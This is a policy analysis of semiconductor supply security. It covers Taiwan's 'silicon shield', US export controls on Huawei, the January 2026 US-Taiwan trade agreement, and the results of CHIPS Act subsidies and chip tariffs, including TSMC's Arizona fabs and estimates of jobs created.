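The better the export controls work, the more the loss of TSMC would favour China in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Nearly all of Nvidia's chips pass through Taiwan, and hardly any of Huawei's still do. If Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants stopped, Huawei would out-produce Nvidia unless Nvidia could replace 4% of its supply. If China's government believed AI would decide its rivalry with the US, as many supporters of the controls do, this could give it a reason to attack Taiwan, or at least less reason not to.

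This seems very unlikely to outweigh an 11% fall in GDP and the risk of a nuclear war. The controls also still let China buy most of what it gets from Taiwan, including older chips and finished phone processors from foreign designers. They have probably weakened the chip part of the deterrent somewhat, but the trade part remains.

The second part of the silicon shield is the American commitment to Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan and that Washington should use this to make the case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, made a similar appeal in September, saying that the economic impact of a conflict could exceed that of the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict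 could exceed WWII's* (2026)). Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns against letting chips commit the United States to a war over the island. A war fought to protect the fabs would defeat its purpose if it destroyed them.

History doesn't show that the American commitment to defend Taiwan depends on chips. The United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was a small company that few Americans had heard of. TSMC's growth hasn't settled American policy either, since President Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan even with TSMC at the height of its importance. David Feith, the former National Security Council official, calls Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but still worries that it spends too little on its defence (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst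 says*). His position doesn't depend on how well chips protect Taiwan.

### Taiwan's technology rules and the trade agreement

Many in Taiwan want to keep the shield, however much protection it provides. The newest processes also bring high wages and a dense network of suppliers, and TSMC develops new processes fastest when its research engineers work beside the production lines.

In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule that limits the technology a chipmaker may use abroad to at least two generations behind its best in Taiwan. With 2 nm now in volume production in Taiwan, the rule, counted strictly, would allow 5 nm and 4 nm abroad today, and 3 nm once the next generation arrives. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act lets the government refuse large foreign investments that would harm national security or the economy. In August 2025, prosecutors used the National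 Security Act, which punishes theft of Taiwan's most sensitive chip technology, against people accused of stealing TSMC's 2 nm secrets.

The rule would keep American fabs two generations behind, or four to six years if each generation takes two to three years. That lag is a serious handicap for phones. It matters less for AI accelerators, which often use a process one generation behind the newest, but the best accelerators would still depend on Taiwan.

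The trade agreement of January 2026, by contrast, encourages chip production to move to the United States. Besides the $250 billion of investment and the chip-tariff relief, it lowered the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that moving 40% of the industry was impossible. The agreement is compatible with the N-2 rule, which limits how new the technology used abroad can be, not how much TSMC can produce there. TSMC could build very large fabs in America and still keep the newest two generations in Taiwan.

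Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, expected the agreement to make little difference to Taiwan's growth, since nothing had been holding back its AI exports. The general tariff has also lost its original legal basis, because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind such tariffs doesn't authorise them. USTR has proposed an overcapacity tariff for Taiwan, also up to 15%, that would restore much of the general tariff.

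Some of Taiwan's supporters don't want chip production to become more concentrated there. Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution said in September that the island should avoid depending too heavily on chips and expand production with trusted partners abroad, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026). If the "silicon shield" is as weak as its critics believe, Taiwan would lose little by following that advice.

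### One foundry as a checkpoint

The concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few companies makes US export controls easier to enforce. Smugglers can move finished accelerators through hundreds of resellers, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make new leading-edge designs outside China. In May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September. Huawei kept launching phones with processors TSMC had already delivered, but it had no new advanced processor of its own until August 2023, when it released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC.

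Taiwan's export rules reinforce the American ones. In June 2025, the government added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply them.

When export controls rely on a single checkpoint, one failure can also let through a large amount of computing power. TSMC reportedly made more than 2 million accelerator dies for a customer that passed them to Huawei, enough for about 1 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use two dies each. By Epoch AI's measure, each chip has about 0.79 of an H100's computing power, so the total is roughly 790,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Huawei will make in all of 2026.

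The United States would find it hard to punish TSMC for such mistakes. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. At TSMC's recent rate of profit, it earns $1 billion in about four days. Washington has much harsher tools, including cutting a company off from American equipment, but using them on TSMC would stop production for Nvidia and Apple. Threatening to use them can work on a small distributor, but the threat isn't believable against TSMC because the United States can't do without its chips.

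Spreading production to Samsung and Intel would give the United States more sites to monitor, all of them in the United States or allied countries. It would lose little control, because the rules already apply to all three companies. It would also be able to punish one of them, as a regulator ordinarily can.

### What would narrow the range

The cost of an interruption depends largely on how long buyers go without chips, which is roughly:

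weeks without chips = length of the interruption + time to restart − stocks

Bloomberg's estimate of the cost of a blockade works out at about $113 billion a week ($5.9 trillion ÷ 52). If a blockade stopped the fabs for eight weeks, they took another 13 weeks to restart, and customers held four weeks of chips, buyers would go without for 17 weeks, at a cost of about $1.9 trillion. If the fabs could restart in three weeks, the gap would shrink to seven weeks and the cost to about $0.8 trillion. Doubling stocks to eight weeks would save less than half as much as the faster restart. Losses wouldn't grow in a straight line, but the example shows how much the cost depends on the restart time, which is disputed.

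TSMC probably has good internal estimates of its restart time, and governments that depend on it could ask for them in confidence. Taiwan could test whether its grid can keep the fabs and their suppliers running if gas shipments stopped, and publish enough of the result to convince outsiders. BIS could ask American companies how many weeks of leading-edge chips they hold and how many of their designs a second foundry is ready to make, much as it asked about older chips. Counting the accelerators that companies can both make and package outside Taiwan would be more useful than another figure for TSMC's market share.

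The likelihood of a crisis is harder to estimate than its cost. Engineers and accountants could narrow the cost estimate considerably, but the likelihood depends on decisions that a few people in Beijing may not have made yet. Bloomberg Economics rates the likelihood of war as "low" and of a blockade as "very low", without giving numbers. If "very low" means 0.5% a year, a $1.9 trillion interruption has an expected cost of $9.5 billion a year. If it means 2%, the expected cost is $38 billion a year.

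## What the subsidies and tariffs have produced

In December 2026 TSMC's Arizona site had one fab in volume production, a second still being equipped, and a packaging plant in early construction. If its Taiwan fabs stopped, American customers could still get 4 nm processors from Arizona but would struggle to turn them into AI accelerators. Four years of subsidies and nearly two of tariff threats have so far produced much more construction than chips. This is partly because fabs take years to build, so it matters whether the projects are on schedule and whether companies would have built them anyway.

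### TSMC's Arizona site

TSMC planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona when it chose the site in 2020, and now plans to spend $265 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, President Trump put the figure at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that the total had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
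| --- | --- | --- |
| First fab | 4 nm class | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and the newer A16 | Volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December, no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

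TSMC planned to start moving machines into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and by July it was preparing the site for a fourth (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

TSMC (2022) announced that the first fab would start making 4 nm chips in 2024 and the second would start making 3 nm chips in 2026. The first opened on time, but the second is running about a year late. In July 2023, TSMC had postponed the first fab to 2025, saying that too few local workers knew how to install chipmaking machines. Construction unions objected to its plan to bring workers from Taiwan, and the two sides did not settle until that December. A month later, TSMC postponed the second fab, partly because it was unsure about its federal grant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by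 the CHIPS Act* (2026). The slow process of awarding subsidies therefore contributed to the delay.

TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will follow almost five years later.

TSMC says only that its whole Arizona site will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. In 2020 it planned 20,000 a month for the first fab. Apple says that fab is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. A wafer holds about 500 working phone-sized processors, so 100 million of them would take 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month. Some of Apple's chips are smaller, which lowers the estimate, but other customers also use the fab, which raises it, so 20,000 a month is a plausible figure for current output. That would be about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million wafers a year that TSMC can make worldwide, counting all processes.

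The fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. The claim is part of the company background in an announcement celebrating TSMC's investment, but the amount Apple buys makes it believable.

Estimates of the extra cost of manufacturing in Arizona vary widely. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeats Morris Chang's figure of 50%, which dates from before the Arizona fab had made a chip. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD between 5% and 20% more. Her figure is more recent, but it reflects the price AMD pays, not TSMC's own costs.

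Chen reports that the first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits, but this does little to narrow the range. Across the company, TSMC has about $41 of operating costs for every $100 of sales. If costs in Arizona were 50% higher, TSMC would still make about $38 of profit on the same sales there.

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but the processors from it still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan. TSMC's two Arizona packaging plants should open by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), and Amkor plans to open one nearby at about the same time. Before 2028, the Arizona site will therefore do little to protect the supply of AI accelerators from a crisis in Taiwan. Even after the plants open, most of the high-bandwidth memory will come from South Korea.

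### Intel and its new shareholder

The government's stake in Intel changed the terms of the company's subsidies more than their size. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 9.9% of the company, with $5.7 billion coming from Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion from a programme for military chips. Intel no longer has to meet the construction milestones attached to the factory grant. But if Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

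The US government gave up its main contractual means of making Intel build on time, but gained a way to discourage the company from selling its fabs. Intel had already postponed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031 because it lacked the demand to fill the plant.

Intel's newest process, 18A, is its answer to TSMC's 2 nm. It entered volume production in Arizona in late 2025, and yields had reached 70% by November 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. That is lower than the 85% that 丰宁 reported in September. The two figures may describe different chips, because yield depends heavily on size. If 70% of dies measuring 115 mm² work, about the size of the main part of a laptop processor, the formula used earlier for SMIC gives:

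defects per mm² = −ln(0.70) ÷ 115 ≈ 0.0031

yield at 800 mm² = e^(−0.0031 × 800) ≈ 8%

Designers can salvage some large dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the real figure would be higher. But a good yield on laptop chips doesn't show that Intel could make large accelerators cheaply.

Intel's 18A production had reached as much as 15,000 wafers a month by July, according to a report described in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026). Intel has also cut the cost of 18A by 40%, but its foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). At that rate, the foundry business would lose almost as much in 14 months as the government put into the whole company.

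Intel needs outside customers to share the cost of its fabs, and it announced its first for 18A on 18 November 2026. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unnamed company will use an improved version called 18A-P. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) reports that 18A-P entered trial production in June and that Intel has not disclosed the contract's size or when volume production will begin. The announcement suggests that the designs 丰宁 had already listed for 18A and 14A were mostly early commitments rather than production contracts.

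Microsoft separately agreed to use Intel's advanced packaging for chips it designs itself. The agreement could reduce American dependence on Taiwan sooner than Intel's 18A manufacturing process does, because Intel already has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico.

### Samsung and the memory makers

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. It later delayed full production to 2025 while pressing Washington to pay its grant faster, according to industry media. The grant of about $4.7 billion covers nearly 13% of a planned $37 billion investment, a larger share than TSMC received. Samsung lacked a large customer until Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips.

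Micron has postponed its first New York fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030 and prioritized Idaho, where it expects to make its first wafers in 2027. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package memory but not make it, so the plant will still need wafers from South Korea when it opens in 2029.

### Few new fabs for older chips

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59% was for leading-edge logic, 20% for leading-edge memory and 10% for current-generation and older chips. That 10% is about $3.1 billion, which is more than the $2 billion Congress reserved for older chips but small given how much concern officials express about them. The awards to Texas Instruments ($1.6 billion) and GlobalFoundries ($1.5 billion) total about the same amount.

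The clearest success is Texas Instruments' first new fab in Sherman, Texas, which began production in December 2025 and makes simple analog and control chips for cars, factories and many other uses. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in 2021 but gave no timetable. Local media reported that it was waiting for the CHIPS Act before submitting construction plans.

Two other projects show that grants can't make up for weak demand. Microchip, which makes controllers for cars and industrial machines, had a preliminary agreement for $162 million. When its customers cut orders in 2024, it paused its application and decided to close an Arizona fab because it had more capacity than it could use. Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide chips for electric cars, had a preliminary agreement for $750 million. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, after borrowing heavily to build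 plants for customers whose orders grew more slowly than expected. It later received about $700 million in cash from the chip tax credit, which didn't depend on the department approving its grant.

Twelve companies had preliminary agreements, covering 18 projects, but no final award on public record by June 2026. The programme's funding ended with the 2026 budget year, so any new effort for older chips would probably need more money from Congress.

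Leading-edge fabs received most of the money partly because they cost much more than fabs for older chips. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that leading-edge companies alone had asked for more than $70 billion and that she had about $28 billion for them. The choice also made sense for security, because American buyers had several suppliers for most older chips but depended on Taiwan for the newest ones. During the glut of 2023 to 2025, few makers of older chips wanted much more capacity. Demand has since recovered, but companies that didn't apply in 2023 can't use the programme to respond to 2026 prices.

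### What the tariffs have shown so far

The only new chip tariff in force provides little evidence of how buyers would react to a broad one, because importers paid it on almost none of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that Hsiao counts for the first half of 2026. Estimates of a broad tariff's effects therefore rest on assumptions.

The most widely cited one comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published in June, assumes that the government ends the data-centre exception and also extends the duty to all chips and servers. It starts with the share of data-centre spending that goes on computing equipment, then multiplies this by the share of equipment that is imported and by the tariff rate:

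78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

CCIA treats the result as a tax on building data centres and divides the builders into three groups. It assumes that large technology companies using their own money would cancel, move or delay 10% of their spending. Developers that rely on debt would do so with 40%, because the tax would wipe out most of their expected return, and the remaining builders with 20%. Weighted by each group's share of construction, the total is:

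(60% × 10%) + (30% × 40%) + (10% × 20%) = 20%

CCIA expects builders to spend $2.25 trillion from 2026 to 2030. A fifth of that is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year. CCIA counts each lost dollar of investment as a dollar of lost GDP, then uses Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links falls in output to unemployment, to estimate 243,000 lost jobs.

The first calculation uses published data, but the 10%, 40% and 20% figures are judgements. If builders reacted half as strongly, the cost would also halve. CCIA cites a report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 already face delays, so some of the lost spending it blames on the tariff might slip past 2030 even without the tariff. Okun's law describes the whole economy in a downturn, but an electrician who loses work on a data centre may find it at a fab or power station.

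CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff.

Two other estimates show how much a tariff's effects depend on its design. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, assumes a 25% duty on chips for ten years. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* includes a case with broad exemptions.

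| Source | Tariff | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF | 25% on chip imports for ten years | $1.6 trillion of GDP in total |
| CCIA, June | 25% on chips and servers for data centres | $90 billion of GDP a year |
| CCIA, June | The same, with servers exempt | $36 billion of GDP a year |
| CCIA, June | 10%, with servers exempt | $16 billion of GDP a year |
| American Action Forum | 25% with wide exemptions | $4 billion in higher costs |

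ITIF puts the fall in purchases of computers and similar goods at only $12.5 billion, so most of its $1.6 trillion figure must come from slower growth in the rest of the economy. The link between those purchases and wider growth is much harder to measure than the price of a server.

CSIS also modelled several tariffs, in a brief that CCIA helped fund. Its highest estimate is that a 100% tariff would add $1.4 trillion to data-centre costs. That estimate appears to apply the tariff to every chip, although only 60% of the chips Americans use are imported, according to the brief. Taxing only imports would add about $860 billion. CSIS concludes that a tariff would add little to data-centre costs if it exempted companies that commit to manufacturing in America. The administration has promised roughly that kind of relief, so it may never adopt the policy on which the large estimates are based.

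The same exemption makes the tariff's benefits hard to see. If nearly every large company qualifies by promising to build, the government collects little money and has to judge whether the promises are real. The Department of Commerce attributed TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in July to the trade deal with Taiwan. In the same press release, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the investment was to support "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. Both may have contributed, and the department and Wei each had reason to give the explanation that suited their audience.

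On 6 December Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American-made chips would meet half of domestic demand, up from less than 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). The president's January proclamation put the share at about 10%, so Lutnick was probably using a narrower measure. Starting from 10%, meeting half of demand would take five times today's output, even if demand stayed flat. CSIS cites an industry projection that American capacity will triple by 2032.

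### What economists have measured

Most research on the CHIPS Act so far has studied jobs, because employment data arrive years before the new fabs can affect chip supply. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) compares counties exposed to the act with others and estimates that the act created about 15,000–16,000 chip industry jobs nationally, with another 15,000–30,000 in related work. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, Verhoogen says the results show that companies weren't simply being paid for what they would have done anyway.

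That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Counties with chip plants were also affected more than other counties by the pandemic chip shortage and the AI boom, either of which could have led companies to hire. The Congressional Research Service cites research that found chipmakers hiring in anticipation of subsidies from June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act. But the shortage was severe that summer and also gave them a reason to expand, so the timing doesn't show which caused the hiring.

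Wu and Liu, in *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Boston Fed working paper from August 2026, studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where both TSMC and Intel are building. For each industry, they took the 40 most similar counties without a large chip project and weighted them to match Maricopa's record before construction began in 2021. The difference after that date is their estimate of the projects' effect:

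- Construction gained about 9,700 jobs.
- Suppliers gained about 7,100, mostly in wholesale trade and technical services.
- Chip manufacturing showed no measurable net change, because Intel cut jobs while TSMC hired.

The total averaged 16,800 jobs and reached 26,500 in 2025. Federal grants come to about $550,000 for each of those 26,500 jobs, or nearly $1 million with tax credits, compared with $22,000–$125,000 in earlier studies of government stimulus.

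The $550,000 figure is probably too high. Dividing TSMC's and Intel's full awards of $6.6 billion and $7.9 billion by 26,500 jobs gives about $547,000, so the calculation appears to count all of Intel's grant toward Arizona, although part of it was for other states. Wu and Liu also expect the cost per job to fall as production grows, since their data cover less than a quarter of the promised investment. Still, chip fabs are clearly an expensive way to create jobs. In Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten and her colleagues call the gains modest for the money but note that many lawmakers cared more about secure supply.

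Goldberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether chipmaking has features that justify a subsidy, and used policy documents and a model of the industry to compare support across countries. They found that China's subsidies are large but not exceptional for the size of its market. This weakens the claim that China is uniquely generous, though a subsidy in proportion to a very large market can still push down world prices.

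Goldberg and colleagues find that knowledge spreads across borders, but they stress that foundries learn from foreign customers and equipment suppliers only as long as those companies choose to share what they know. Governments can also restrict this sharing, as Taiwan does by limiting the technology TSMC may use abroad. The 2024 paper left simulations of the subsidies' effects to later work, so it doesn't show whether the CHIPS Act was worth its cost.

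### How much companies would have built anyway

The AI boom explains why TSMC is building more fabs, but it doesn't fully explain why so many are in Arizona, where they cost more and take longer to open. CSIS puts the average time from permitting to first production at more than three years in the United States, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below. Without American policy, some of that capacity would probably have gone to Taiwan, though customers such as Apple and Nvidia have their own reasons to want a second location.

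Grants can explain only a small part of the expansion. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of its planned investment when that stood at $65 billion. TSMC has since raised its plans by $200 billion without getting a larger grant, so the grant is now 2.5% of the $265 billion total. The tax credit could be worth far more. If half of the extra $200 billion qualifies, a 35% credit would be worth $35 billion to TSMC, more than five times its grant.

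TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the credit's deadline for starting construction, without announcing when production would begin. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company with billions of dollars at stake and no fixed opening date has an obvious reason to start construction before the deadline.

However, Intel's project in Ohio, Samsung's in Texas and Wolfspeed's in North Carolina all stalled with awards or preliminary agreements but too few customers. Companies with plenty of customers built far more than their grants required. This suggests that demand determined whether large projects went ahead, while policy had more influence on where and when companies built them. Texas Instruments is harder to interpret because it broke ground in Sherman three months before the CHIPS Act passed, when the bill was already moving through Congress.

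The share of investment that policy caused makes a large difference to its value:

public cost of each extra dollar invested = subsidy rate ÷ share of investment that is extra

A 35% subsidy costs taxpayers 70 cents for each extra dollar of investment if half of the investment depends on the subsidy, and $3.50 if only a tenth does. For AI chips, the boom has probably moved the cost towards $3.50, because companies short of capacity need less incentive to invest. A larger share of the investment in older chips probably depends on the subsidy, but there has been much less investment in them.

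### Japan and Europe

TSMC built a fab faster in Japan than in Arizona. Construction in Kumamoto began in April 2022, a year after Arizona, and both sites reached volume production in late 2024. Japan's government agreed early to pay around 40% of the cost, and TSMC chose older and simpler processes there, so the comparison somewhat overstates Japan's advantage. The European Union's 2023 Chips Act set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but EU auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. Intel abandoned its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, despite an offer of about €10 billion, which again suggests that subsidies aren't enough without customers. In June 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal and replace the 2023 law, according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

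### Evidence that would settle the question

If Congress lets the tax credit lapse, economists could test its effect by comparing the fabs that companies start in 2027 and 2028 with those they started just before the deadline. A brief dip followed by a recovery would mean that the credit mainly affected when companies built, while a lasting fall as TSMC kept expanding in Taiwan would mean that it affected where they built. Extending the credit would help companies, but economists could not then make this comparison.

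The Commerce Department already has some of the missing evidence. Grant applicants had to submit financial forecasts for their projects, and those forecasts should show which projects looked profitable without federal money. The department could let independent researchers study them in confidence. The 12 companies without final awards could also serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, since some lost their awards because of weak demand or poor finances.

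The best single measure of whether the policy has made supply safer would be the number of AI accelerators that companies can make, package and fit with memory without sending anything through Taiwan. That number is probably close to zero today. TSMC and Amkor plan to open their packaging plants by about 2028. If companies are still sending processors from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging in 2029, the investment will have improved security much less than its size suggests. For older chips, BIS could repeat its survey and count how many parts that once had a single Chinese source now have an American or allied one.
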